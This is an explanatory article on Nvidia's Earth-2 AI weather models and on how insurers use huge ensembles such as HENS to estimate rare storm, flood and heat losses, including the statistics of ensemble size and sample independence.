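# Very large AI weather ensembles for insurance and extreme-event risk: Nvidia's Earth-2 models in use

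## What Nvidia released, and why insurers want thousands of forecasts

A very large AI weather ensemble is a set of thousands of forecasts, or simulations of whole seasons, that a neural network produces for the same period. Outside ordinary forecasting, it is mainly used to study storms, floods and heatwaves too rare for the historical record to show how likely they are. Physics-based models could in principle simulate enough of these events, but running them for thousands of simulated years would take an impractical amount of computing, and a trained neural network needs far less.

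Much of the insurance industry's work with such ensembles runs on Earth-2, a collection of weather models and software from the chip company Nvidia. On 26 January 2026 Nvidia added three open models to it. In a Reuters report that day, *Nvidia unveils AI models for faster, cheaper weather forecasts*, Nellis quoted Mike Pritchard, Nvidia's director of climate simulation research, as saying that insurers already run ensembles of about 10,000 simulations. The published insurance trials, from the insurer AXA and the flood-modelling firm JBA Risk Management, used an older model, SFNO (the Spherical Fourier Neural Operator, a version of Nvidia's FourCastNet), rather than any of the three new ones. They ran it with Huge Ensembles (HENS), a method developed by researchers at Berkeley and Nvidia.

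### Why one forecast is not enough

No weather service can measure the atmosphere everywhere, so every forecast starts from a slightly wrong picture of the present. The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that small errors in that picture grow quickly. Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *HealDA*, write the growth as

$$\|\delta x_t\| \approx \|\delta x_0\|\, e^{(\lambda+\delta\lambda)t}$$

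Here $\delta x_0$ is the error in the initial conditions, the state of the atmosphere from which the simulation starts, and $\delta x_t$ is the error at time $t$. The rate $\lambda$ is a property of the atmosphere, and $\delta\lambda$ is the amount that flaws in the forecasting model add to it. In practice the error roughly doubles each day. At that rate it would be about a thousand times its original size after ten days, but the growth levels off once the forecast is no better than a random day from the same season. Halving the initial error therefore keeps the forecast useful for only about one more day.

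Forecasters therefore run an ensemble, a set of simulations of the same period that differ in their starting state, in the model or in random noise. Each simulation is a member. If 12 members out of 50 bring a hurricane ashore near Tampa, the forecaster can put the chance at about 24%, provided that the ensemble's past probabilities have closely matched how often the events happened. The members can also show distinct outcomes that their average would hide. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) shows that for Typhoon Bualoi in 2025, the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) split into separate clusters of possible tracks.

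An ensemble of 50 forecasts, roughly what ECMWF runs, describes the likely outcomes fairly well, but insurers care more about the unlikely ones. An outcome with a 1-in-1,000 chance will be missing from a 50-member ensemble about 95% of the time, while an ensemble of 10,000 should contain about ten examples of it.

### Physics models and AI models

Numerical weather prediction (NWP) is the established way to make a forecast. A computer solves the equations of fluid dynamics, thermodynamics and radiation to simulate the atmosphere forward in time (Ashcroft and Poulston, *AI weather forecasting*). Each additional ensemble member requires repeating the whole calculation. Before the forecast begins, the weather service must also merge millions of observations into one consistent starting state, which is called data assimilation. At ECMWF, this step takes roughly 40% of the operational computing,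 according to Gupta and colleagues.

An AI weather model is a neural network that has learned from decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one, without solving equations of motion. The training data usually comes from ERA5, a European reanalysis that blends observations with a physics model to reconstruct a complete gridded history of the weather. Atlas, the network behind one of Nvidia's new models, is a typical example. In *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026) trained it on data from 1980 to 2019. Each snapshot has 75 variables on a global grid of 721 by 1,440 points, or nearly 78 million numbers, and the network predicts the snapshot six hours later. To forecast 15 days ahead, it makes 60 such predictions in a row, a procedure called a rollout. Errors can compound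 because each prediction after the first starts from the network's own imperfect output.

AI models are awkward for insurance because their training data cover a few decades that contain few of the catastrophes insurers want to simulate. Chalumeau and colleagues, several of whom work at AXA, write that AI models now beat leading physics models on average, but that whether this success extends to extreme events "remains contested".

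### How a storm becomes a loss

Insurers do not price a policy from a weather forecast. They use a catastrophe model, software that turns simulated hazards into damage and then into insured losses. Gao (2026), in *From Manual Construction to AI-Driven Scenario Emergence*, divides it into three modules:

- The hazard module supplies the event set, a catalogue of simulated storms or floods with their frequencies. It typically holds tens of thousands of events.
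- The vulnerability module takes the wind speed or water depth at each insured building and estimates the damage.
- The financial module applies the terms of the policies, such as deductibles and limits, to work out what the insurer pays.

Suppose an event in the catalogue puts half a metre of water into a house worth $400,000, and the vulnerability module estimates the damage at 20% of the value, or $80,000. With a $10,000 deductible, the insurer pays $70,000. The software repeats this calculation for every house and every event, and adds up the results.

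What comes out is an exceedance curve, which gives the probability that losses in a year reach or exceed each amount. People in the industry usually quote the return period, the inverse of that probability. A 1-in-200-year loss has a 0.5% chance of arriving in any year, and nothing stops it from arriving two years running. Darr, Kaminski and Waller (2026), in *Broker Overview*, a presentation from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, give an example of typical results for one company. (Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy for themselves.) Some of their rows, converted to millions of dollars:

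| Chance in any year | Return period | Loss from a single event | Total loss over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | $3m | $5m |
| 2% | 50 years | $85m | $87m |
| 1% | 100 years | $200m | $202m |
| 0.5% | 200 years | $300m | $310m |
| 0.4% | 250 years | $500m | $520m |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | $900m | $910m |

The two loss columns belong to different curves. The occurrence curve gives the chance that the loss from one event exceeds a threshold, and the aggregate curve gives the chance that the combined losses from all events in a year exceed it.

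This company loses $9 million in an average year, but its 1-in-200-year event costs more than thirty times that. The curve is also steep where the data are scarcest. The single-event loss rises from $300 million at a probability of 0.5% to $500 million at 0.4%, so an analyst who misjudges a frequency by a tenth of a percentage point could be wrong by $200 million.

### Why fifty years of records cannot fix a 1-in-200-year loss

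If a type of flood has a 0.5% chance of occurring in any year, there is about a 78% chance (0.995 to the power of 50) that 50 years of records contain none. Simple counting would then give a probability of zero. In the other 22% of cases, counting would give an annual rate of at least 2%, or at least four times the true value. Even 200 years of records would lack such a flood more than a third of the time.

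Statisticians deal with this by fitting a curve to the smaller floods and extending it. This can work, but it assumes that very large floods follow the same pattern as moderate ones, and 50 years of data offer almost no way to check that assumption.

High-quality weather records cover about 50 years, and often less, according to Nvidia's 2025 account of the JBA trial, *Powering Flood Risk Assessment with NVIDIA Earth-2*. The same account says that a robust analysis of 1-in-200-year floods needs several hundred years of weather data. Hurricane records go back to the mid-1800s, but they become more reliable only with the satellites of the 1970s, as Rakotoarimanga, Meynadier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimation of extreme tropical cyclone risk using AI-weather models*.

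So the makers of catastrophe models have always had to invent events. According to Gao, they usually copy historical events and vary their parameters, which expands a few hundred records into tens of thousands of synthetic ones. A modeller might move a storm's landfall along the coast or lower its central pressure. Gao objects that modellers build each region and peril separately, so El Niño, which shifts the odds of storms and floods in many places at once, enters only through correlations they set by hand. Gao also objects that the events include only peak intensity, without the day-by-day course that matters for crops or interrupted businesses. Nvidia's *Spotlight*, an article on AXA's hurricane trial, adds that such methods produce variations on past storms rather than new ones and cannot capture how likely one hurricane is to follow another.

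Neither Gao nor Nvidia is a neutral judge of the old method, because Gao is proposing a replacement and Nvidia sells the chips it would run on. But Darr and colleagues, who work for a broker that uses the existing models, partly agree with the criticism. They ask whether catastrophe models reflect the current view of risk and answer "No – but they still have their place". Their reason is that modellers calibrate against past decades, when the climate was slightly different from today's, a problem that longer records would not solve.

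Physics-based simulation can create events that have never happened, and an AI model can do the same with less computing. If a network generated 10,000 realistic and independent years, about 50 of them should contain a 1-in-200-year event. If the network's hurricanes are systematically too weak, generating more of them will only make the wrong answer more precise. The simulated years also aren't independent if all 10,000 members start from the same day in September. Such an ensemble samples what could follow from that day, which is useful for estimating how much worse a particular storm might have been, but it is a poor guide to an ordinary year. An event set needs members from many starting dates, or simulations that run until their starting conditions no longer affect the weather they produce.

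### The release of 26 January 2026

Nvidia presented the new models at the annual meeting of the American Meteorological Society in Houston. Nvidia, in *NVIDIA Launches Earth-2 Family of Open Models* (2026), called the result the first fully open and accelerated set of AI weather tools, "open" meaning that anyone can download the trained models, adapt them and run them on their own hardware. The three additions were:

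- Earth-2 Medium Range, built on Atlas, forecasts the weather of the whole globe up to 15 days ahead. In the tests of Kossaifi and colleagues it beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on most variables, and its best version beat GenCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, over about the first week.
- Earth-2 Nowcasting, built on an architecture called StormScope, predicts satellite and radar images of storms at kilometre scale for the next six hours. Pathak, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations*, found it far ahead of a leading US physics-based storm model over the first two hours, with most of the advantage gone by the third.
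- Earth-2 Global Data Assimilation, built on HealDA, turns 24 hours of satellite, balloon and other observations into initial conditions in under a second on a single graphics processor (GPU). Forecasts that start from them lose less than a day of useful range compared with forecasts that start from ERA5, as Gupta and colleagues measured it.

Two Nvidia models that were already in the collection matter at least as much for insurance:

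- CorrDiff does downscaling: it derives fine local detail from coarse weather fields.
- FourCastNet3 is a later relative of SFNO that produces global ensembles directly, using random perturbations inside the network to make each member different.

Medium Range and Nowcasting were available for download immediately, and Nvidia expected to release Global Data Assimilation later in the year. The storm model now also has a European version, StormScope-EU, which produces two-hour forecasts from Meteosat satellite images, according to *NVIDIA*, a post by the weather-data company Earthmover.

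Of the new models, Medium Range is the most plausible candidate for building an event set, a catalogue of hypothetical storms, probably with CorrDiff adding local detail. Nowcasting looks only hours ahead and does not directly predict hail size or wind speed, on which damage to roofs and cars depends. Global Data Assimilation helps anyone who needs a fresh forecast quickly, but an event set can start from past states already in ERA5.

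Pritchard chose insurance as his example of a practical use. Nellis explains that an insurer looking for outliers needs many ensemble members, but a physics model takes a long time to calculate each one in enough detail to show whether a particular property floods. Pritchard said "the tension is gone, because once trained, AI is 1,000 times faster," so "you're free to run massive ensembles." He added that "insurance companies are running like 10,000-member ensembles."

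That last sentence is in the present tense, so Pritchard was reporting what insurers do now, which is a stronger claim than saying the new speed would let them do it. In the published quotations he named no company or model, and he did not say whether the results are used in pricing or capital decisions. Nvidia's announcement of the same day is more restrained, describing AXA as generating thousands of hypothetical hurricane scenarios within a research and development programme. Both accounts can be true, since a research team can run 10,000 members. But the single ensembles publicly described in connection with the trials are about a tenth of that size: 1,008 members for JBA's winter floods and 1,024 for a Hurricane Helene demonstration that accompanied AXA's trial.

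### The trials and the new models

JBA and AXA described their trials in March 2025, ten months before the release, so the trials are very unlikely to have used the new models. Ashcroft and Poulston, writing for JBA, say they based their simulated winters on SFNO and HENS. Meynadier, Renard and colleagues (2025) report using the same pair for AXA's hurricanes in *Use of NVIDIA FourCastNet model to improve tropical cyclones risk modelling*. Poulston, Koch and Ertl (2026) give a fuller scientific account of the JBA work in *Evaluation of AI-based seasonal weather ensembles as input for fluvial flood risk*, which came out after the release but still builds on HENS.

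AXA's work has progressed somewhat since then. For a conference in May 2026, Rakotoarimanga and colleagues described a system on Earth-2 that produces hundreds of downscaled large ensembles, but they did not name the weather model it uses. In October 2026, Chalumeau and colleagues published a test of FourCastNet3 on 125 past tropical cyclones, with 50 ensemble members for each. FourCastNet3 is newer than SFNO but is not one of the three January models. The study measured forecast quality and did not calculate losses. As of early December 2026, no insurer appears to have published a trial of Medium Range, Nowcasting or Global Data Assimilation.

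The hurricanes and floods in the insurers' trials came from a different network, so the accuracy scores that Nvidia published in January are very weak evidence about them. An insurer also couldn't simply switch to the new network. Marius Koch of Nvidia, in a passage he contributed to Ashcroft and Poulston's article, wrote that one reason for choosing SFNO was that it can run for a long time and still follow the seasonal cycle. JBA's simulations ran for up to 112 days. Kossaifi and colleagues tested Atlas out to 15 days, so an insurer that wanted whole seasons from Medium Range would first have to find out whether it stays realistic for more than seven times as long as that.

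## Deciding how many members to run

An insurer that wants to know how bad a storm now forming in the Gulf of Mexico could become needs a different ensemble from one that wants the loss with a 0.5% chance of arriving in any year. The storm question concerns a conditional distribution: given the atmosphere as it stands today, what could happen next? The annual question covers every state from which a year might begin. If $s$ is a starting state and $L$ is the year's loss, the two are related by

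$$P(L > x) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(L > x \mid s)$$

Adding members to one forecast makes the estimate of only one term, $P(L > x \mid s)$, more precise. It gives no information about the other starting states or how often each occurs.

### Why 10,000 members are not 10,000 years

Insurers already know the number 10,000 from catastrophe models. Oasis LMF, whose software runs such models, describes a 10,000-year simulation as common in its guide *Modelling methodology*. Such a simulation contains 10,000 versions of a year under current conditions. Kaczmarska, Jewson and Bellone (2017) explain in *Quantifying the sources of simulation uncertainty in natural catastrophe models* that events within a simulated year may depend on each other, since storms can cluster, but the years are independent.

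For the HENS dataset in *Huge Ensembles Part II*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) ran 7,424 members for 15 days from each of the 92 days of June, July and August 2023. That comes to 10,245,120 simulated days, or 28,050 years by their count. But those years contain no winter storms, and every simulation starts from the weather of the same summer.

A stricter way of counting comes from oceanography. Breivik, Aarnes and colleagues (2014), in *Wind and Wave Extremes over the World Oceans from Very Large Ensembles*, collected nine years of ECMWF's ten-day forecasts, issued twice a day with 51 members each. They let each of the roughly 335,000 forecasts stand for six hours of weather:

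$$9 \times 365.25 \times 2 \times 51 \times 6\ \text{hours} \approx 229\ \text{years}$$

The conversion holds only if the forecasts are uncorrelated, their distribution matches observations right into the tail, and the model's climate does not drift as ECMWF upgrades the model. The group set out these conditions in an earlier study, *Wave Extremes in the North East Atlantic from Ensemble Forecasts* (2013), and tested independence by estimating extremes from separate members. The results were very similar to those from the whole ensemble.

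This method needs forecasts with little skill, because if the members still predicted the same storm next week, the ensemble would count that storm many times. The conditional question needs forecasts that still depend on their starting state. Mahesh and colleagues also chose day ten, but they did so because their forecasts still beat the climatological average there. Both choices are defensible, because by day ten the members have spread widely but still depend slightly on their starting state. Even a small leftover correlation matters a great deal when thousands of members share a start.

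### How far into the tail one forecast reaches

For the conditional question, Mahesh and colleagues measure the value of a larger ensemble by its "information gain", the distance of the most unusual member from the ensemble mean, in standard deviations:

$$G_n = \frac{\text{largest } |y_i - \bar{y}| \text{ among the } n \text{ members}}{\mathrm{sd}(y)}$$

Here $y_i$ is the value in member $i$, such as the average temperature over land, and $\bar{y}$ and $\mathrm{sd}(y)$ are the mean and standard deviation of $y$ across the $n$ members.

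If the values follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the chance that one member lies within $x$ standard deviations of the mean is $2\Phi(x)-1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance that all $n$ independent members do is that number to the power $n$. Differentiating gives the probability density of the largest departure, and averaging over it gives the expected gain:

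$$E[G_n] = \int_0^\infty 2n\,x\,\phi(x)\,\bigl(2\Phi(x)-1\bigr)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density. For 7,000 members the integral comes to just over 3.9, hence the statement that about 7,000 members reach 4 standard deviations. Mahesh and colleagues used this figure as a guide and settled on 7,424 because their computing and storage allowed it. They describe a 50-member ensemble as reaching about 2 standard deviations, although their own formula gives about 2.5.

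The returns diminish quickly. Increasing the ensemble from 50 members to 7,000 adds about 1.4 standard deviations. Another 140-fold increase, to about a million, adds only one more.

The gain is also an average over many possible ensembles, and it includes departures both above and below the mean. Under the Gaussian assumption, a single 7,424-member ensemble has only about a 37% chance of containing a member more than 4 standard deviations from the mean, and about a 21% chance of containing one that much hotter than the mean.

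The Gaussian curve fits the HENS results closely for averages over all the world's land, as expected when each average combines so many local values. But Mahesh and colleagues found significant departures from the curve at individual grid cells. Insured buildings stand at individual locations, so 7,000 is a rough planning figure for an insurer. The standard deviation also measures the spread of the forecast members rather than the variability of the climate. When the members agree closely, a value 4 standard deviations from their mean may be ordinary weather for the season.

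A heatwave in Kansas City on 23 August 2023 shows what the extra members can add. The heat index, which combines temperature and humidity, reached 43°C. Ten days earlier, none of the members of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble had both the temperature and the humidity as high as they turned out to be. HENS had some members that did, as well as some with a hotter, drier heatwave and others with no heatwave. An insurer or a grid operator could use these counterfactuals to ask what a slightly different week would have cost.

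Larger ensembles also give more precise probabilities. For Shreveport, Louisiana, on the same date, 10 members of a 58-member version of the ensemble exceeded a threshold for extreme heat, a probability of 17%. In the full ensemble, 1,340 of 7,424 members did, or 18%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 8.6% to 28% for the small ensemble and from 17.1% to 18.9% for the large one. These intervals cover only the error from having a finite number of members. If the model runs too cool, that bias affects both ensembles.

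Extra members improve ordinary forecasts only slightly. Mahesh and colleagues found that a standard score for the whole forecast distribution improved by less than about 5% between 58 and 7,424 members. When extreme heat occurred, a score restricted to the hot part of the distribution improved by about 20%. A model that predicts heat too often can get a misleadingly good score on this kind of measure, so they checked the ensemble's reliability, which stayed about the same.

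The right ensemble size depends on how far into the tail the user needs to look. An unbiased estimate of the forecast's 90th percentile took about 1,000 members, while the 99.9th percentile took about 7,000 when read directly from the ranked members.

### How many years a 1-in-200-year loss needs

For the annual question, suppose an analyst simulates $n$ independent years and counts those in which the loss exceeds some amount. The share of such years is an estimate of the annual probability $p$. Its variance is $p(1-p)/n$, so its standard error, relative to $p$ itself, is

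$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

For rare events, the relative error is close to one divided by the square root of the expected number of events. At $p = 0.005$, 1,008 independent seasons (the size of JBA's winter ensemble, if its members were independent) should contain about five events, which gives a relative error of 44%. With 10,000 seasons the error falls to 14%, and reducing it to 5% would take about 80,000.

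An error of 44% makes an estimated return period unreliable. In about a quarter of all sets of 1,008 seasons, a 1-in-200-year season would occur either at most twice or at least eight times. The analyst would then estimate its return period as at least 504 years in the first case, or at most 126 years in the second.

The effect of this sampling error on the loss estimate depends on how steeply losses rise. With 10,000 independent years, one standard error at the 0.5% level is 0.07 percentage points. On Guy Carpenter's example curve, an error of that size could raise the estimated 1-in-200-year single-event loss from $300 million to about $440 million. An equal error in the other direction would lower it by only about $14 million, because the curve is much flatter on that side.

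Zhang (2022), in *Required Sample Size in Capital Modeling*, turns the problem round and asks how many simulated years will keep the error in the loss below a chosen amount $a$ with 95% probability:

$$N = \left(\frac{1.96}{a\,f(x_p)}\right)^2 p(1-p)$$

In this formula, $p$ is the percentile, such as 0.999, and $x_p$ is the loss at that percentile. The density $f(x_p)$ measures how concentrated the simulated losses are near $x_p$. Losses are sparse in the far tail, so $f(x_p)$ is small there and $N$ is larger.

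Zhang applies the formula to a hypothetical mid-sized insurer with $1 billion of property premiums. Estimating its average annual catastrophe loss to within $2 million takes 9,100 simulated years. Estimating the 1-in-1,000-year loss to within $100 million takes 149,700 years, and estimating the 1-in-2,000-year loss to the same tolerance takes 309,800. Both losses are between $1 billion and $2 billion, so that tolerance is a fairly loose 5% to 10%. By this standard, 10,000 members is a small ensemble for capital modelling, even if every member is an independent year.

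Losses are easier to estimate for large, spread-out portfolios. Kaczmarska and colleagues, who worked for the catastrophe modelling firm RMS, examined a European flood model with 50,000 simulated years. For large national portfolios, the standard error was typically 2–3% of the 50-year loss and 3–5% of the 500-year loss. The error in the 500-year loss is smaller than the 10% error the counting formula gives for the 500-year probability, because a national loss rises fairly slowly as the event becomes rarer.

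They also found cases in which simulating more weather would hardly help. In a typical postcode area, the simulated floods accounted for about 80% of the sampling variance in the average annual loss on homes, but only 15% for industrial buildings, where uncertainty about how badly each building would be damaged accounted for 75%. An insurer covering a few factories would gain more from drawing extra damage samples, which takes much less computation than simulating new years of floods.

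### When members share a starting year

All these figures assume independent years, but AI ensembles usually start many members from the same date. Suppose there are $K$ starting years with $m$ members each, so that $n = Km$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two members from the same starting year in whether they exceed the threshold. The variance of the estimated probability then has two parts:

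$$\frac{\rho\,p(1-p)}{K} + \frac{(1-\rho)\,p(1-p)}{Km}$$

This is the same nested structure that Kaczmarska and colleagues use for damage samples within simulated years. Extra members shrink only the second part. Setting the total equal to $p(1-p)/n_{\text{eff}}$ gives the effective sample size, the number of independent seasons that would be equally informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

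With ten starting years, 1,000 members each and a correlation of 0.01, the 10,000 members are worth about 910 independent seasons. Adding more members to the same ten years could never raise the figure above $K/\rho$, or 1,000. Spreading the same 10,000 members over more years helps a great deal:

| Starting years | Members per year | Effective seasons ($\rho = 0.01$) | Relative error at $p = 0.5\%$ |
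|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 99 | 142% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 910 | 47% |
| 40 | 250 | 2,865 | 26% |
| 80 | 125 | 4,464 | 21% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 14% |

For rare events, even a correlation of 0.01 between members that share a starting year means that the starting year strongly affects the outcome. Suppose a flood can happen only in one year out of three, when the oceans are in a favourable state, and has a 1.5% chance in those years. Its overall probability is 0.5%, and the correlation is almost exactly 0.01. An analyst who happened to pick ten starting years with only one favourable year among them would estimate the probability at about 0.15%, however many members each year had.

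Analysts can estimate $\rho$ from the ensemble by comparing how much the share of extreme members varies between starting years with the variation expected by chance. The estimate will be poor with only a few starting years. It seems sensible to use nearly every year in ERA5 before adding many members to any of them.

The formula also casts some doubt on the larger counts of simulated years. If the 51 members of each forecast used by Breivik and colleagues had a correlation of 0.01, their 229 simulated years would be equivalent to about 153 independent years. Their archive also covers only nine years of starting conditions. They treat this as an advantage because the climate barely changes over nine years, but so short a period includes few slow swings such as El Niño.

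### Extrapolating from a smaller ensemble

Extreme value theory offers a possible way to manage with fewer members. It supplies the mathematical forms that the tails of distributions approach far from the centre. The analyst keeps only the values above a high threshold $u$, fits one of these forms to them and extends it. In the version Mahesh and colleagues use, the value at percentile $\alpha$ (0.999 for the 99.9th) is

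$$x_\alpha = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{\theta_u}{1-\alpha}\right)^{\xi} - 1\right]$$

Here $\theta_u$ is the share of values above the threshold, $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ sets the shape. The tail has an upper limit if $\xi$ is negative, but has no limit and thins out slowly if $\xi$ is positive.

Most of the difficulty lies in estimating $\xi$. Suppose that the heaviest daily rainfall exceeds 100 mm in 5% of years and that $\sigma$ is 20 mm. The 1-in-1,000-year rainfall is then 165 mm if $\xi$ is −0.1, 178 mm if it is zero and 219 mm if it is 0.2. Fifty values are rarely enough to distinguish these shapes. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) makes the general point that such methods learn only from the observations relevant to the tail, which are far fewer than the full sample.

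Extrapolation can work well when it draws on thousands of simulated years. In *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, Paciorek and Cooley (2025) generated 10,560 years of US weather with ACE2, an AI climate model that can run indefinitely and is not part of Earth-2. That was enough to read the 1-in-1,000-year and 1-in-10,000-year values directly from the simulations and compare them with the extrapolated values.

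For rainfall, the fit matched the direct values when it used only about the 500 wettest days out of nearly 3.9 million at each location. The more common method, fitting a curve to the wettest day of each year, gave values much too high in the wettest places because many of those yearly maxima are not extreme enough for the theory to apply. Both methods worked for temperature.

With the 500-day fit, the standard error of the 1-in-100,000-year rainfall was generally below 15% of the estimate. Paciorek and Cooley treat the years as independent, although all of them reuse the sea temperatures and other external conditions of 2001 to 2022. If years with the same conditions had a correlation of 0.01 for some event, the 10,560 years would provide only as much information as about 1,800 independent years. Paciorek and Cooley acknowledge that the 22 years may not be representative, and they did not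 test whether ACE2's extremes are realistic.

Extrapolation also helped in HENS. Using extreme value theory, Mahesh and colleagues needed 3,000 members to estimate the 99.9th percentile of the day-ten forecast without bias, compared with 7,000 when reading it directly from the ensemble. With fewer than 3,000 members, both methods gave values that were not extreme enough.

### The heat of summer 2023

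*Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (Risser, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether extrapolation from about 50 members can replace a huge ensemble. Four of the nine authors work at Nvidia, including Mike Pritchard, who made the claim about 10,000-member insurance ensembles. The study uses the HENS data to examine how much hotter summer 2023 could have become, given the weather from which each forecast started.

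For every land location, the study took the highest temperature that each member forecast for day ten across all 92 starting dates. This gave 7,424 possible summer maxima from HENS and 50 from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The study then fitted an extreme value distribution to the 50 ECMWF maxima and extended it to the 99.9th percentile.

Observed heat fell outside the range of ECMWF's 50-member ensemble in 5.8% of cases and outside the range of the 7,424-member HENS in 0.6%. Part of this gap comes from ensemble size alone. If the observed value behaved like one more member drawn from the same distribution, it would fall above or below all 50 members in 2 cases out of 51, or 3.9%, and above or below all 7,424 members in 0.03%. ECMWF's ensemble therefore missed about one and a half times as many cases as an ideal ensemble of its size, and HENS missed about twenty times as many. HENS still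 missed far fewer cases overall, but most of its remaining misses probably come from errors in the model, which extra members would not fix.

On 30.6% of land, the 99.9th percentile in HENS was clearly hotter than the value extrapolated from ECMWF's 50 members, typically by 1–3°C. On 7.3% of land, including most of Greenland and parts of Russia, Alaska and eastern China, the HENS value was exceptionally unlikely according to the extrapolation. On 41.1% of land, the extrapolated value was almost certainly higher than the HENS value.

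This comparison changes the model as well as the number of members, and the two models have different average temperatures. Their raw distributions of summer maxima were statistically indistinguishable on only 22.2% of the area studied, but removing the difference in means raised that share to 97.1%. Some of the 30.6% may therefore be places where SFNO simply runs warmer than ECMWF's model.

A cleaner test compares HENS with an extrapolation from 58 of its own members. The extrapolated values were almost 0.25°C too cool on average. In some places HENS was more than 1°C hotter, and occasionally 4°C hotter. The 95% uncertainty intervals were slightly too narrow, containing the HENS value in 91.7% of places, even though they averaged 2.7°C wide. Most of the local differences were not statistically significant.

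Risser and colleagues conclude that brute-force sampling is better when computing allows it. Their evidence supports this when the alternative is extrapolating from 50 members, mainly because the extrapolated values are so uncertain. It does not show that extrapolation fails with a few thousand members, where the HENS and ACE2 results suggest it helps. The direct estimate from 7,424 members is also inexact, because only about seven of them lie above the 99.9th percentile.

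The paper also warns against judging an ensemble by its hottest member, because "sample maxima grow with ensemble size regardless of information content". A poor model with a million members could easily produce a higher maximum than a good one with 50. The paper therefore compares a fixed percentile, which stabilizes as members are added, and reports how often the ensemble's range includes what happened.

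SFNO also receives no information about the land surface, while ECMWF's model includes soil and vegetation. Soil moisture contributed to the extreme 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest. SFNO can respond to dry ground only to the extent that it affects the air's starting temperature and humidity, so its hottest members could be too hot in some places and too cool in others.

The study does not estimate the annual chance of such heat. Risser and colleagues deliberately tied every forecast to the summer of 2023, and they say that estimating return periods would require more starting dates and longer rollouts to make the samples independent.

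## Generating the members

SFNO is deterministic, so running it 7,424 times from one starting state would produce 7,424 identical forecasts. To produce different members, HENS changes both the starting state and the network, while FourCastNet3 and Atlas feed random numbers into a single network at every step.

### What SFNO takes in and predicts

Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain the design of HENS in *Huge Ensembles Part I*. Their SFNO receives 74 maps of the atmosphere, called channels, on a 0.25° grid (about 28 km between points at the equator) and predicts the same 74 channels six hours later. Sixty-five of them give the temperature, humidity, two wind components and geopotential (in effect, the height of a pressure surface) at 13 pressure levels. The other nine are air temperature and dewpoint near the ground, two measures of pressure, the total water vapour in the column,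 and the two wind components at 10 and 100 metres. The network also receives but does not predict the angle of the sun, the height of the terrain and a map of land and sea.

SFNO's variables include neither rainfall nor sea temperature. A flood modeller therefore needs a second network to estimate rain from SFNO's output, and a slow ocean signal such as El Niño can affect a simulation only through its initial atmospheric conditions.

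Inside the network, an encoder turns the values at each grid point into 620 numbers. Each of eight processing blocks then converts maps of these numbers into spherical harmonics, which are wave patterns on a sphere that range from planet-wide to local. The block multiplies each wave by a learned factor, converts the result back into maps and then mixes the numbers at each point. A decoder turns the output of the last block into the 74 predicted maps. Using spherical harmonics accounts for the Earth's shape, which reduces the errors that build up over a rollout.

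### Why one deterministic network gives too little spread

Mahesh and colleagues trained SFNO to minimize the mean squared error of its six-hour predictions. Suppose the wind at some place will be either 10 or 30 metres per second, with equal chances. A prediction of 20 always has a squared error of 100, while a prediction of 10 has a squared error of either 0 or 400, an average of 200. Training therefore pushes the network towards 20, a wind speed that never occurs. Across a map, this averaging blurs small features whose position is uncertain.

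Blurring also keeps members that start from slightly different states too close to each other, because a network that smooths small features can erase a small disturbance before it grows and spreads to larger scales.

Forecasters check for this with the spread-error ratio, which divides the typical distance between the members and their mean by the typical error of that mean. If the real weather behaves like one more member, the ratio is about 1. A lower ratio means the ensemble is too narrow, or underdispersed, and an insurer who counted its extreme members would underestimate the risk.

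To reduce the blurring, Mahesh and colleagues tried larger networks, comparing versions with 48 million, 218 million and 1.1 billion learned weights. The smallest version shrank the maps internally by a factor of six, and the largest by a factor of two. As a quick test of spread, they combined forecasts started at nine consecutive times into one ensemble. The largest network came closest to a ratio of 1 and kept the most small-scale detail.

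The HENS team also left out a common stage of training in which a network learns from forecasts run over several time steps. This stage usually improves average accuracy, but the team suspected that it makes forecasts blurrier. Individual HENS members kept a steady amount of detail at each scale over 15 days.

### Checkpoints stand in for model error

All members run with the same network share that network's errors. Mahesh and colleagues therefore trained SFNO repeatedly, starting from different random weights each time. The resulting checkpoints fit past weather about equally well but produce different forecasts, and these differences represent uncertainty about the model.

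The researchers trained 34 model checkpoints. To decide how many to use, they measured the spread of five-day forecasts from random sets of 4 to 34 checkpoints, starting from 52 dates in 2018. The spread levelled off at about 29 checkpoints, so they used 29, though they published all 34.

This method captures only errors that vary from one training run to the next. All 29 checkpoints have the same architecture, training data and training objective. If ERA5 makes the strongest hurricanes too weak, all 29 will probably do the same, so their agreement would not be evidence that the winds are right.

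### Bred vectors stand in for errors in the starting state

The simplest way to represent errors in the initial conditions is to add random noise to them. Earlier studies, however, had found that simple Gaussian noise gives AI ensembles too little spread. Mahesh and colleagues turned to bred vectors, a method that the US global ensemble formerly used. It finds the patterns in which errors grow fastest by running the forecasting model itself:

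1. Take the state of the atmosphere a few six-hour steps before the forecast is due to start. Add random noise, correlated over about 500 km, to the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, roughly 5.5 km up.
2. Run SFNO forward one step from this perturbed state and one step from the unperturbed state.
3. Subtract one result from the other. The difference now covers all 74 channels.
4. Rescale the difference to a fixed size.
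5. Add it to the actual state at the next time, and repeat the run, the subtraction and the rescaling until the cycle reaches the start of the forecast.
6. Add the final pattern to the initial conditions to make one member, and subtract it from them to make another.

The rescaling in step 4 is

$$\Delta = 0.35 \times \mathrm{RMSE}_{48} \times \frac{f_p - f_u}{h(f_p - f_u)}$$

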